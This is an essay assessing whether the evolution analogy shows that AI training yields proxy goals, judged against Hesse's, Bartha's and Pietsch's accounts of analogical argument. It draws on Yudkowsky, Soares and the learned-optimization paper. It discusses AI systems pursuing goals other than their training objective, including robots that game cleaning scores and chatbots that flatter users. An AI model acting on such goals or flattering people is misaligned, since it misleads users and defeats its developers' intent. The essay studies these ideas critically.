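# Does the mechanism that gave humans proxy goals carry over to AI training? The evolution analogy judged by Hesse's and Bartha's criteria

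## The argument from human evolution and its claim about mechanism

The argument from human evolution concerns what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems will pursue after training. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet most humans do not treat leaving descendants as the aim of their lives. They want food, sex, status, friendship and many other things for their own sake, and many use contraception. AI training also depends on results, because a computer repeatedly adjusts a system to score better on some measure. Several writers on AI safety infer that the trained system may well pursue something other than that measure, as humans pursue things other than reproduction.

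This is an argument from analogy. Its source (the case it argues from) is human evolution, and its target (the case it argues to) is AI training. Philosophers of science, chiefly Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha, have worked out conditions for judging such arguments, and these depend heavily on what causes what in the source. It therefore matters what the argument's advocates claim about causes, and their claims differ.

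### What the advocates claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, drew the comparison long before today's AI systems existed. In an early essay, reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, he contrasted humans with imagined agents who cared only about passing on their genes. These agents would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up candy as soon as it harmed their reproductive prospects. Women past childbearing would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net burden.

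Yudkowsky (2022) made the comparison a premise in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than humans will kill everyone. Point 16, as worded in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, concerns the loss function, the quantity that training pushes down. Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not by itself make the AI represent that function internally and keep pursuing it in new circumstances. His first reason is that this failure occurred in human evolution, "the only case we know about". He also sees "deep theoretical reasons" to expect it again, because a search with limited resources first finds solutions that score well without aiming at the score.

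Point 21 supplies part of the theory. A mind with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and selection or training can correct the errors. Goals get no comparable correction, because two minds with different goals can behave alike in every situation that training covers, which leaves no basis for favouring one over the other. Yudkowsky expects this to hold both for natural selection and for gradient descent, the procedure behind most AI training.

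Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had claimed much less. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* is about trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search through possible plans or outputs for those that rank high by some criterion of their own. That criterion may differ from the one used in training, and the paper uses evolution to illustrate this. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that selection gave them. Human brains also search and plan, but for goals other than spreading their genes. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the comparison to stand up to intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an "evocative analogy" and "to some extent, an existence proof". They rest their case on separate arguments about machine learning.

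Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the comparison in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Soares summarised it on the podcast Clearer Thinking by saying that a liking for sweet and fatty food led human ancestors to eat well, and then technology brought Oreos and Doritos. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of their online supplements to the book, gives more detail on causes, using the example of squirrels that hoard nuts. Squirrels with a slight instinct to hide food survived more winters. A squirrel that wanted only to spread its genes, and hid nuts as part of a plan, might have done even better, but such a plan takes a brain that understands winter, food and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to get through winters before any such brain was available, so selection arrived at the instinct. In their account,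 gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever most easily produces useful behaviour straight away, even when this builds in drives that nobody intended.

That is a claim about mechanism, and a second supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, repeats it in general form, saying that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters" until the required outward behaviour appears. The supplement concedes large differences between the two processes, and it denies that training would give an AI human love or friendship, since these depended on particulars of human evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares carry over to AI the existence of a gap between goals and training, but not the particular goals that filled the gap in humans.

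The argument also appears in university teaching. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes from an undergraduate course at Queen Mary University of London, Hanada (2026) calls humans "a famous example" of a system whose objectives came to differ from those of the process that made it, and cites contraception and the taste for sweet food. Hanada presents this as the same phenomenon as an image classifier learning a misleading pattern from its training pictures. A physics student who learns the argument this way also learns the claim about mechanism, without the caution in Hubinger's footnote.

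### Selection and training

Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that the variants leave different numbers of offspring, and that the variation is at least partly inherited. When these conditions hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common, though nobody intends it. Biologists measure success by inclusive fitness, an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including its effects on relatives weighted by relatedness. A mother's relatedness is one half to her own child and one quarter to her full sister's child, so saving two of her sister's children who would otherwise have died counts as much as having one more child of her own.

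A proxy goal is something a system pursues for its own sake that correlated with success during selection or training but is not the objective itself. The standard example is the human taste for sugar. Among early humans, sweetness correlated with calories, and calories with survival and reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that linking the tongue to an existing system of pleasure was a much simpler change than linking pleasure to an understanding of nutrition. As a result, humans want sweet things regardless of how those things affect their health or reproduction.

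In a further supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on why an AI might pursue something other than its training objective, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss how far humans want fitness itself. They note that sperm and egg banks drew no crowds when they opened, although they offered some people the chance of hundreds of offspring. They also report an online poll that asked whether respondents would pay one dollar to have a million children born next year, each carrying one of the respondent's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, about 51% accepted; at a price of $10,000, 30% did. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. A child takes only 23 from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,000, which makes the refusals more striking. The poll is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not take it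 very seriously, because the respondents came from Yudkowsky's Twitter following and the offer came from "a shady superbeing". Still, it is hard to imagine half of a population of pure fitness-seekers refusing.

A proxy goal does little harm to the objective as long as pursuing one also serves the other. The two diverge under distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training or selection and the conditions of later use. For most of human history, satisfying the desire for sex led to children. Reliable contraception let people satisfy the desire without having children, and it spread too quickly for selection to respond. In point 15 of his list, Yudkowsky emphasises that human behaviour still served fitness reasonably well when farming began and diverged from it only later, during a rapid burst of new technology. Before then, an observer who compared human motives with birth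 rates would have found little wrong.

In AI training, the counterpart of fitness is the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve. It may be a loss, which should go down, or a reward, which should go up. A network contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for all of them together and J(θ) for the loss that the network incurs on its training examples. Gradient descent then repeats one step:

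θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ

The derivative ∂J/∂θ gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter were slightly larger. The computer moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the small number ε sets the size of the move. The formula does not refer to what the network represents or pursues, so the computer makes changes that lower the loss regardless of how they affect either.

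Hanada gives an example of a misleading pattern. Suppose engineers train a network to name the animal in a picture, some of the dogs are Siberian Huskies photographed in snow, and no other animal in the collection appears with snow. The network can lower its loss by associating white backgrounds with dogs. It then does well on the training pictures but calls a fox in the snow a dog.

A classifier of this kind has learned a wrong cue, but it does not pursue anything, so it does not have a proxy goal. Hubinger and colleagues use an imaginary maze to show how an agent could pursue one. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn exactly the same reward, so the training record cannot show which one was trained. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not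 doors, the door-seeker goes to a door, while the red-seeker goes just as competently to a red object.

The gap in the maze is between the training objective and what the agent pursues. Developers can also choose an objective that doesn't match what they intend, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The distinction matters for the flattery of recent chatbots, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to the squirrel's hoarding. If training rewarded users' approval, a chatbot that flatters to win approval is pursuing more or less what training rewarded. Its nearest human counterpart would be a person who wanted as many descendants as possible. The flattery is evidence that developers chose a poor objective, but weaker evidence that training produces goals other than its objective, as the comparison with evolution requires.

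### Possible, likely, or produced by the same mechanism

The case of human evolution could support any of three conclusions about AI: that a trained system's goals can diverge from its training objective, that they probably will, or that the process that gave humans proxy goals also operates in AI training. Advocates of the analogy switch between these conclusions, sometimes within a sentence, although each requires quite different evidence.

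Showing that something is possible takes little evidence. Humans are a counterexample to the general rule that any process which selects hard enough for a result will produce minds that pursue that result. One counterexample refutes the rule, however it came about and whether or not evolution resembles gradient descent in any other way. Hubinger and colleagues claim roughly this much. Their qualifier "to some extent" is still appropriate, because humans refute the general rule without showing that gradient descent in particular is an exception to it.

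Few informed people now hold the general rule that a system trained on a reward will pursue that reward. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist says that human evolution has refuted this rule. The optimist agrees and calls the rule a dumb idea, but she remains an optimist. She thinks that different training set-ups produce different goals in ways that people can learn to predict, and she asks why the outcome of one very unusual process should settle the outcome of another. The pessimist answers that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but that the differences do not affect the lessons he draws. The two disagree about this claim, and he does not show that it is true.

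Claiming that divergence is likely requires some idea of how often it happens, and a single case is a poor guide to that. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea of a rate, turns one occurrence in one trial into a probability of two thirds for the next. That probability would be alarming, but the rule assumes that the next trial is of the same kind as the last, and the sceptic doubts that training is the same kind of process as evolution. Yudkowsky counts only cases in which an outer process produced a general intelligence, which leaves him with humans. A critic who counts trained networks in general has far more cases, all made by gradient descent, though most of them are far less capable than the systems at issue. We cannot tell from the human case which of these is the better sample.

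The third conclusion, the mechanism reading, would settle that question if it were true. If the causes that produced human proxy goals are also at work in training, then training is the same kind of process in the respect that matters, and the human outcome is a reason to expect a similar one. The mechanism reading gives the argument most of its force. It is also the hardest of the three to establish, because showing that a cause is present in training requires first identifying what that cause was in human evolution.

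The human taste for sugar can be explained in at least two ways. One explanation is that wanting sugar and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour among early humans, so selection could not favour one over the other. This is Yudkowsky's point 21, and it would apply to any process that works on results, including gradient descent. Another is that no early human had a concept of genetic fitness, so none could desire it. A language model trained on biology textbooks, and on a good deal of text about how engineers train language models, does not obviously lack the relevant concepts. The first explanation belongs to a broad account of proxy goals and the second to a narrow one. Both fit the human record equally well, so more examples of humans eating ice cream or using contraception will not help us decide between them.

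Yudkowsky and Soares say that a squirrel hoards by instinct partly because instinct was enough, and partly because its ancestors needed to eat before they could understand why. The second reason carries over to AI only if an AI acquires crude drives before it can understand its training objective, and then keeps them. They think it "fairly likely" that a superintelligence made by gradient descent would pass through such a stage. The history of squirrels gives some reason to consider this conjecture about how networks develop, but it cannot confirm it.

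Even if the mechanism reading fails, AI systems could still fail to pursue their training objectives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology, and they may be right for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution. Only the inference from the human case would fail. The strength of that inference depends on which causes gave humans their proxy goals, which is a question for biology, and on whether those causes are present when engineers train an AI, which is a question for machine learning.

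## Hesse's and Bartha's tests for an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy moves from known likenesses between two cases to a further likeness that nobody has yet observed. Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, gives the standard form in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Write P for the features of the source that have known counterparts in the target, P* for those counterparts, and Q for the feature at issue:

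- The source has P and Q.
- The target has P*.
- So, plausibly, the target has Q*, the counterpart of Q.

In the argument from human evolution, P could be that natural selection works on results, and Q that it produced minds with proxy goals. P* is then that gradient descent works on results, and Q* that trained AI systems have proxy goals too. This form alone doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones, since any two things have some features in common.

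Hesse proposed further conditions in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She set out arguments from analogy as tables. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, about whether there are humans on the Moon:

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative |
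| humans | ? | neutral |

Each row is a horizontal relation, a similarity or difference between Earth and the Moon. The relations within a column are vertical, and for Hesse they are typically causal. Earth's atmosphere, for example, is part of what allows humans to live here. The Moon is like Earth in being round but differs in lacking air, and the difference matters more because air has much more to do with the presence of people than roundness does.

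### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill came close to grading arguments from analogy by counting shared properties. If two things agreed in nine of ten known properties, and we knew both things well, he gave a probability of 0.9 that they would agree in another. But properties do not come in units, and Pietsch asks in *A causal approach to analogy* how anyone could weigh a shared colour against a difference in size. The lists are also biased, because an advocate looks for similarities and a critic looks for differences. Either side in the debate over evolution and AI training could lengthen its list at will.

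The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in which exact similarities provide no support for the conclusion. Two swans are related if they have the same colour, and two line segments are related if they are congruent (equally long). Both relations are reflexive (everything bears the relation to itself), symmetric (if A bears it to B, then B bears it to A) and transitive (if A bears it to B and B to C, then A bears it to C). Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups. It would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments also gather in groups, because the three shared properties have nothing to do with why swans flock. Any rule that counts each similarity in favour of an analogy would still give this argument some support.

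### Hesse's three conditions

Hesse requires a material analogy, meaning that the horizontal relations must include observable similarities that people could notice before they had a theory of either case. People recognised the likeness between echoes and reflected light long before physicists had detailed theories of sound and light. She contrasted this with formal analogy, in which two systems obey equations of the same form. For example, a wire and a pipe are formally analogous because the voltage across the wire is proportional to the current, and the pressure difference along the pipe is proportional to the rate of flow. Bartha objects that Hesse's requirement is too narrow. Mathematicians reason well by analogy about things that have no observable properties, and formal analogies have been very influential in physics. Researchers have also drawn formal analogies between natural selection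 and learning.

The causal condition requires the vertical relations in the source to be causal "in some acceptable scientific sense". There must also be no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind could operate in the target. This rules out the swan argument, but Bartha thinks it rules out some good arguments too. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including its crooked path, its noise and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it might also attract lightning, and called for the experiment. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, only that they occurred together, but Bartha thinks this was enough to make the prediction plausible.

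Franklin could infer a correlation from many sparks, but the human case alone supplies none, so an advocate who cannot say what caused human proxy goals has little other support for the analogy.

Hesse's remaining condition is that no essential property or causal relation of the source is known to be missing from the target. She did not define "essential", but suggested that it means closely causally connected to the known similarities. Physicists had developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid. Hesse held that this comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids. Bartha objects that she applied the condition to a pair of things when she should have applied it to a particular argument about them, since whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. For example, the Moon's lack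 of air defeats an argument from its similarity to Earth that people live there, but not Galileo's argument from the same comparison that it has mountains.

### Bartha's model

Bartha set out his own account, the articulation model, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He starts with the vertical relations and asks the advocate to state exactly how, in the source, the known similarities connect with the feature at issue. He calls this connection the prior association, and the source features essential to it the critical features. The advocate then looks for counterparts of the critical features in the target. The argument has what Bartha calls potential for generalization if there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target and no critical feature is known to be missing there.

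Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, shows the steps with a piece of school mathematics. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length? The prior association is the proof for rectangles. Call the sides x and y, and let c be half the perimeter, so that x + y = c. Then

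area = xy = x(c − x)

The derivative of the area is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. Then y is also c/2, so the rectangle is a square. The critical features are the ones the proof uses, namely the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and the test that finds a maximum from a derivative. Each has a counterpart for boxes. If the sides are x, y and z, with x + y + z = c, the volume is xy(c − x − y), and there is a similar test for functions of two variables. The conjecture about the cube is therefore plausible before anyone proves it. The third dimension doesn't undermine the analogy, even though it looks like a large difference, because the proof nowhere depends on there being only two.

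In the empirical sciences, a causal account usually takes the place of the proof. Pharmacologists know that beta-blockers affect heart rate in animals by blocking the receptors for adrenaline. Adrenaline affects the human heart in the same way, so they expect beta-blockers to affect human heart rate too. The receptors and their role are critical to the analogy, while features such as an animal's fur are not. This is an argument from similar causes to similar effects, as is the argument from human evolution on the mechanism reading. Other good arguments go from similar effects to similar causes. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that there is no electrical force inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of matter, and suggested that electricity also follows an inverse-square law. Bartha distinguishes several types of prior association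 and gives different guidance for finding the critical features of each.

Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, reports the resulting rule that Q* is plausible if and only if we know of at least one critical feature that the target shares with the source, and know of no critical feature that it lacks. Other relevant features are secondary. Sharing more of them strengthens an argument that has passed this test, and lacking more weakens it.

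Because the rule covers only what we know, a critical feature whose presence in the target is still uncertain belongs to the neutral analogy and does not block the argument. Bartha calls a conclusion "plausible" when it is a serious possibility and deserves investigation, even if it is not more likely than not. Degrees of support need a separate treatment.

A contributing cause helps to bring about an effect, while a counteracting cause tends to prevent it. An analogy is therefore weaker if the target case lacks a contributing cause, but stronger if it lacks a counteracting one. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued that because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Ancient Mars was therefore less like Antarctica than present-day Mars is, yet the argument for life is better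 for ancient Mars, because cold is a counteracting cause and microbes that survive despite it should survive more easily without it.

In the reverse case, a counteracting cause is present only in the target. An advocate who checks only whether the target has all of the source's contributing causes will miss it. Bartha's version of Hesse's table can include such a cause, because he counts anything that the target has and the source lacks as a difference. The absence of a counteracting cause can then be a critical feature of the source.

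### Life on Mars

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures might inhabit other planets. He noted that, like Earth, these planets orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about the planets. The British logician Susan Stebbing later found it suggestive because Reid had claimed so little.

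Easwaran traces how later discoveries affected the argument for life on Mars. On Earth, life depends on liquid water and an atmosphere, neither of which was on Reid's list. When scientists found that Mars lacks the water and air that life here needs, the argument became much weaker. They then found that Mars had both several billion years ago, which restored much of the case for ancient life but not for present life. The cold had also seemed a serious difference until biologists discovered organisms living in the ice and rocks of Antarctica.

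Reid listed having a moon as a similarity between Earth and Mars without explaining why it should matter. Some scientists have since conjectured that life on Earth began in tide pools, which would make a moon important. But the moons of Mars are too small to have raised such tides. If the conjecture is right, the description "has a moon" fits both planets but hides a critical difference between them. Descriptions such as "works on results" could hide differences between natural selection and gradient descent in the same way.

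Some of these changes came from learning about Mars. Others came from learning what life on Earth requires, which changed the list of critical features. Research on the source alone can therefore strengthen or weaken an argument from analogy. For the argument from human evolution, that would be research on how humans acquired their goals.

### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Policy-makers who adopt a programme because it succeeded elsewhere are also arguing from analogy, as Weber and Wang (2025) point out in *Analogical reasoning and evidence transfer in evidence-based policy*. One of their examples is class size. Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, describes the source case, a four-year trial in Tennessee called STAR, with 79 schools and around 7,000 children. The researchers randomly assigned children and teachers to classes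 of 13 to 17, classes of 22 to 25, or classes of 22 to 25 with a teacher's aide. Children in the small classes did better in reading and mathematics, especially in the early grades and among minority and poor children. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, estimates the gain at about three extra months of schooling four years later.

In 1996 California passed a law to cut class sizes in the first four years of school by about a third, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). Cutting every class by a third requires 50% more classes for the same number of children, and each new class needs a teacher and a room. The legislature acted in the spring, and many classes were smaller by the autumn. Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, reports that the state added 18,400 classes in the first year, an increase of 28%.

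One suggestion for why small classes helped in Tennessee is that a child in a small class has less chance to avoid taking part, and the teacher spends less time keeping order. Small classes have these effects only if other conditions are met. WestEd, an education research agency, notes that every STAR teacher had state certification for the grade they taught, and that the schools had no trouble finding rooms. Cartwright calls such conditions support factors and compares them to the ingredients of a pancake, since leaving out one of four ingredients does not give three quarters of a pancake. In Bartha's terms, support factors are critical features of the source.

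California ran short of both. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, and many of the least qualified went to the most disadvantaged schools, where pupils had stood to gain the most. Some classes met in unsuitable places, and others took rooms away from activities that had helped children learn. Cartwright reports that the programme generally failed to improve results and in some cases made them worse.

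Thompson distinguishes obstacles that already exist in the target from those the treatment creates. A drug that works in a trial may fail with ordinary patients because they forget to take it, which is an existing obstacle. Widespread use of antibiotics creates a new one by breeding resistant bacteria. In California, the policy itself caused the drop in teacher quality. A comparison of the two states early in 1996 might have found qualified teachers in most classrooms in both, and so no critical difference. To find the problem, officials had to work out what a sudden demand for thousands of teachers would do to California. Thompson thinks such effects should be easier to predict than existing obstacles, because policy-makers control how they introduce the policy.

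The California programme is less clear evidence about class size than this account may suggest. It spread so fast that few schools with large classes remained for comparison, and the official evaluation was inconclusive. Brookings describes the results of rigorous studies in California and several foreign countries as mixed, and says that studies in Florida and Connecticut found no effect. California's rush to hire teachers cannot explain the lack of effect in Connecticut. Perhaps the Tennessee result depended on something that nobody has identified, in which case the list of critical features is still incomplete.

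### Whether Bartha's test is too easy to pass

Bartha's rule requires only one known critical similarity and no known critical difference. Easwaran worried about this for much of Bartha's book, and Bartha acknowledges in his encyclopedia entry that the model may be "too vague or too permissive". Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, complain that his criteria still depend on ambiguous words, including "relevant" and "critical".

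Bartha's defence is an argument from symmetry, and it begins with someone buying a used car. If two cars are the same in every respect she cares about, it would be irrational for her to prefer either. But she may have to choose with less information. Say she cares about three features, F1, F2 and F3. Cars A and B have the same F1, she knows F2 only for car A, and she knows F3 for neither. If car A is still a live option, car B must be one too, since for all she knows B could turn out to be just like A. The reverse does not hold, because she might reject A for what she knows about its F2 and still keep B on her list.

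To apply this to a scientific argument, Bartha has to account for our knowing more about the source than the target, including that the source has Q. He imagines an earlier time when we knew no more about the source than we now know about the target. It would have been a mistake then to dismiss the possibility that the source has Q, since we later learned that it does. We are now in the same position with the target, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the possibility that it has Q*. Easwaran found that this removed most of the worry.

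This reply to the charge of permissiveness seems convincing to me, but only because passing the test establishes so little. The argument from symmetry shows that we should keep an option open, which we can do without thinking it likely, just as a buyer can keep a dozen cars on her list while expecting to buy one. Passing the test is therefore not enough to show that advanced AI systems will probably have proxy goals.

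The reply is less helpful with the problem of vagueness. A buyer knows what she wants from a car, but a scientist may not know which features of the source produced Q. Bartha accepts that identifying these features takes judgement and depends on context. He imagines an advocate presenting the argument to a polite, moderately sceptical critic, and the two discussing which features are critical until they agree. Easwaran objects that leaving this to good judgement comes close to giving up on a model. The Mars case is somewhat reassuring, because disagreement about what life needs led to research that partly answered the question.

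### A stricter test, and a doubt about all of them

Pietsch wants more than plausibility from analogies used for prediction, such as inferring from mice whether a drug works in humans. He starts from the idea that the prediction holds if and only if the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to the predicted outcome.

This simple version fails in some cases. Two relevant differences can cancel out, as when gravity on a stone is weaker on the Moon but the stone's surroundings accelerate by just enough to make up for it. It is also hard to show that anything is irrelevant in every possible situation. The position of the stars at someone's birth normally has no effect on their life, but it might if they were superstitious and a fortune-teller frightened them. Pietsch therefore defines irrelevance within a context. A switch is irrelevant to a light if the light stays on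 when the switch is flipped and everything else that could affect the light stays the same. His final version requires that all the differences, taken together, be irrelevant to the prediction, given the features that source and target share.

A difference that nobody has investigated does not defeat an argument under Bartha's rule, but under Pietsch's the prediction is not secure until someone has shown that the difference does not matter, or has at least estimated the chance that it does. Reid's argument passed Bartha's test given what people knew in 1785, but could not have passed Pietsch's. The argument from human evolution would also be hard to defend under Pietsch's rule, because natural selection and gradient descent differ in many ways and an advocate would have to deal with all of them.

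Hesse later lost confidence in general tests, and her 1974 book on scientific inference does not mention her three conditions. Bartha's 2015 article traces how she came to think that scientific terms keep changing their meaning. That is a problem for any argument that needs a word to mean the same thing in its premises and its conclusion. "Goal", as applied to a human and then to a neural network, is the kind of word that would have worried her.

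John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can work. Philosophers add conditions to exclude the bad arguments each scheme lets through, but in his view the schemes are "never quite embellished enough". He thinks particular facts support each good argument from analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and compared them to mountain peaks on Earth that catch the sun while the plains are still in shadow. Norton thinks the inference works because straight rays of sunlight create the shadows on both bodies. Given that fact, the bright points must be high ground, and Earth is only a convenient example.

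On this view, the argument from human evolution needs a fact that covers both natural selection and gradient descent. The broad account of proxy goals might be such a fact, but anyone who had established it could apply it directly to AI training, and the human case would then only illustrate it.

Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal rule, and says he never meant his model as one. He also grants that when an analogy succeeds, scientists nearly always find a general fact behind it eventually. But he thinks Norton asks for that fact too early. In the nineteenth century, some physicists suggested that atoms give off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and looked for whole-number ratios among the frequencies in the light from hydrogen. They had no independent reason to think that atoms behave like tuning forks, so on Norton's account they had no warrant for the inference.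 Bartha thinks the idea was plausible and worth testing, although it turned out to be wrong and quantum theory later explained the frequencies in an entirely different way.

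## Which causal features the argument needs evolution and training to share

Bartha's model asks an advocate of the argument from human evolution to begin with humans, and to explain how natural selection gave them proxy goals. That explanation is the prior association, and the features it depends on are the critical ones. The reasons that Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger and colleagues give fit together into a chain of five steps:

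1. Natural selection acts on results, meaning how many descendants organisms leave, and not on what the organisms want.
2. In the original environment, several different goals lead to much the same results.
3. One of these goals is simpler than wanting descendants, or easier for selection to reach for some other reason, and it becomes established first.
4. From then on, nothing in the environment separates this proxy goal from fitness strongly enough for selection to replace it.
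5. The environment changes, and behaviour that serves the proxy goal stops serving fitness.

If AI training has counterparts of the steps that matter, trained systems will plausibly have proxy goals too.

Hubinger and colleagues express the start of the chain in symbols. As before, θ stands for a network's parameters. Let π_θ be its policy, meaning what it does in each situation, O_base the training objective, and O_mesa the network's own goal. They assume that the network is good enough at pursuing its goal to find the best policy for it. Then

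θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here E means the expected value, and argmax means the choice that maximizes the quantity after it. Training searches for the parameters θ* whose policy scores highest on the objective. The network's goal affects the score only through the policy, so two networks with the same policy get the same score even if their goals differ.

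The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* doubts that there is much of a gap between what evolution selected for and what humans want. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, though we could say he breeds them for fitness, since the cows he picks are the ones that leave calves. By the same standard, she argues, natural selection bred humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and humans do want most of these things. This makes human motives look less arbitrary. But the farmer wants milk whether or not it leads to calves, while selection favours mating only so far as it leads to descendants. Sex with reliable contraception counts as mating but does nothing for fitness. Engineers write down the objective for AI training in advance, which leaves less room to redescribe it afterwards.

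### What the chain cannot do without

To find out whether a feature is critical, we can imagine human evolution without it and ask whether humans would still have acquired proxy goals.

Selection on results, rather than on goals themselves, is a critical feature. If a breeder who could read minds had let early humans have children only if they wanted descendants above all else, a love of sugar for its own sake would not have lasted long. Training also selects on results, because the loss is calculated from the network's output. Hubinger and colleagues mention a partial exception, the penalty engineers often add for large parameters, which depends on the network's internals but only very coarsely. They also suggest that a future training method might inspect a network's internal workings and select against proxy goals directly. In 2019 they thought this was out of reach, mainly because researchers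 could not see those workings clearly enough. If such a method worked, the target would lose a critical feature, and the argument would fail for any system trained that way.

The chain also depends on selection producing something with goals. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a bottle cap to show that something can serve a purpose without having a goal. A designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap does not search for ways to keep it in. Humans would have no proxy goals if their brains did not search and plan, and it is often hard to tell whether a given network does so.

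The proxy goal must also overlap with the goal being selected for. If sweet things had been poisonous as often as nourishing, people who sought them out would have died young, and humans would have no sweet tooth.

### How a goal can overlap with the objective

Hubinger and colleagues classify the ways a system can do well in training while pursuing a different goal. Most of their examples involve an imaginary cleaning robot, and each example has a fairly close human parallel.

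Suppose a robot is scored on how clean the floors are, but its goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. It scores well because sweeping makes floors clean. Once it gets the chance, it scatters the dust back on the floor and sweeps again. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this side-effect alignment, because pursuing the robot's goal causes success on the objective. The human taste for sugar is another example, since eating sweet food helped people survive.

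The causation can also run the other way, which is called instrumental alignment. A robot that wants dust inside its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor to get it, until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Similarly, a king who cares only about keeping the throne in his family has many children for that reason. More generally, some third thing may promote both the goal and the objective. A hunter who wants status hunts well to get it, and hunting well also feeds his children. Hubinger and colleagues call all of these cases "proxy alignment".

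"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two possibilities besides proxy alignment. In approximate alignment, the system's goal almost matches the objective, but the system cannot represent the objective perfectly. Someone who wants as many grandchildren as possible is close to wanting fitness. In suboptimality alignment, the system does well only because it is making a mistake. A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist will clean a room if it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. A couple who want no children, but do not know what causes them, may have a large family.

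Overlap can be exact or rough. In another of their examples, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else in the environment can turn it on. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants light both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, so the training record is enough to show that the objective is light. But training selects on behavior, which is the same for both agents.

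Human goals never overlapped with fitness so neatly. People have always taken foolish risks for status, for example. Wherever the overlap was only rough, someone who wanted descendants, and was equally good at everything else, should have left slightly more of them. In the simplest model of inheritance, even a variant that leaves only 1% more offspring than its rivals grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations, unless chance eliminates it early. Rough overlap therefore can't explain by itself why humans lack a dominant desire for fitness. Either people with that desire never appeared, or they were not equally good at everything else.

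### Why selection might reach a proxy goal first

Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect proxy goals, and these help to fill the gap. One is that if many goals fit the training record equally well and only one of them is the objective, most systems that do well will have one of the others. This argument has the same weakness as Mill's counting of properties, because goals have no natural unit for counting. Selection and training also do not draw goals at random, so the number of candidates is a poor guide to which one will turn up.

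A better reason is that proxy goals reduce the amount of thinking needed. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this unnecessary, because selection over many generations has already linked it to injuries that tend to reduce fitness. The child only has to think about avoiding the rock. Someone who wanted only descendants might have left fewer of them than someone who wanted food, company and freedom from pain, because working out what served fitness took so much effort and went wrong so often. This explanation requires a fairly stable connection between the proxy and the objective. It also suggests that proxies are more useful in complicated environments, where there is more to work out. In machine learning, a penalty on long computations would also favor proxies.

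Proxy goals may also take less information to specify than fitness. People sense food and pain directly, so a brief description is enough to pick them out. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so to want fitness itself, they would have needed an inborn model of genes and of how their actions affected the spread of those genes.

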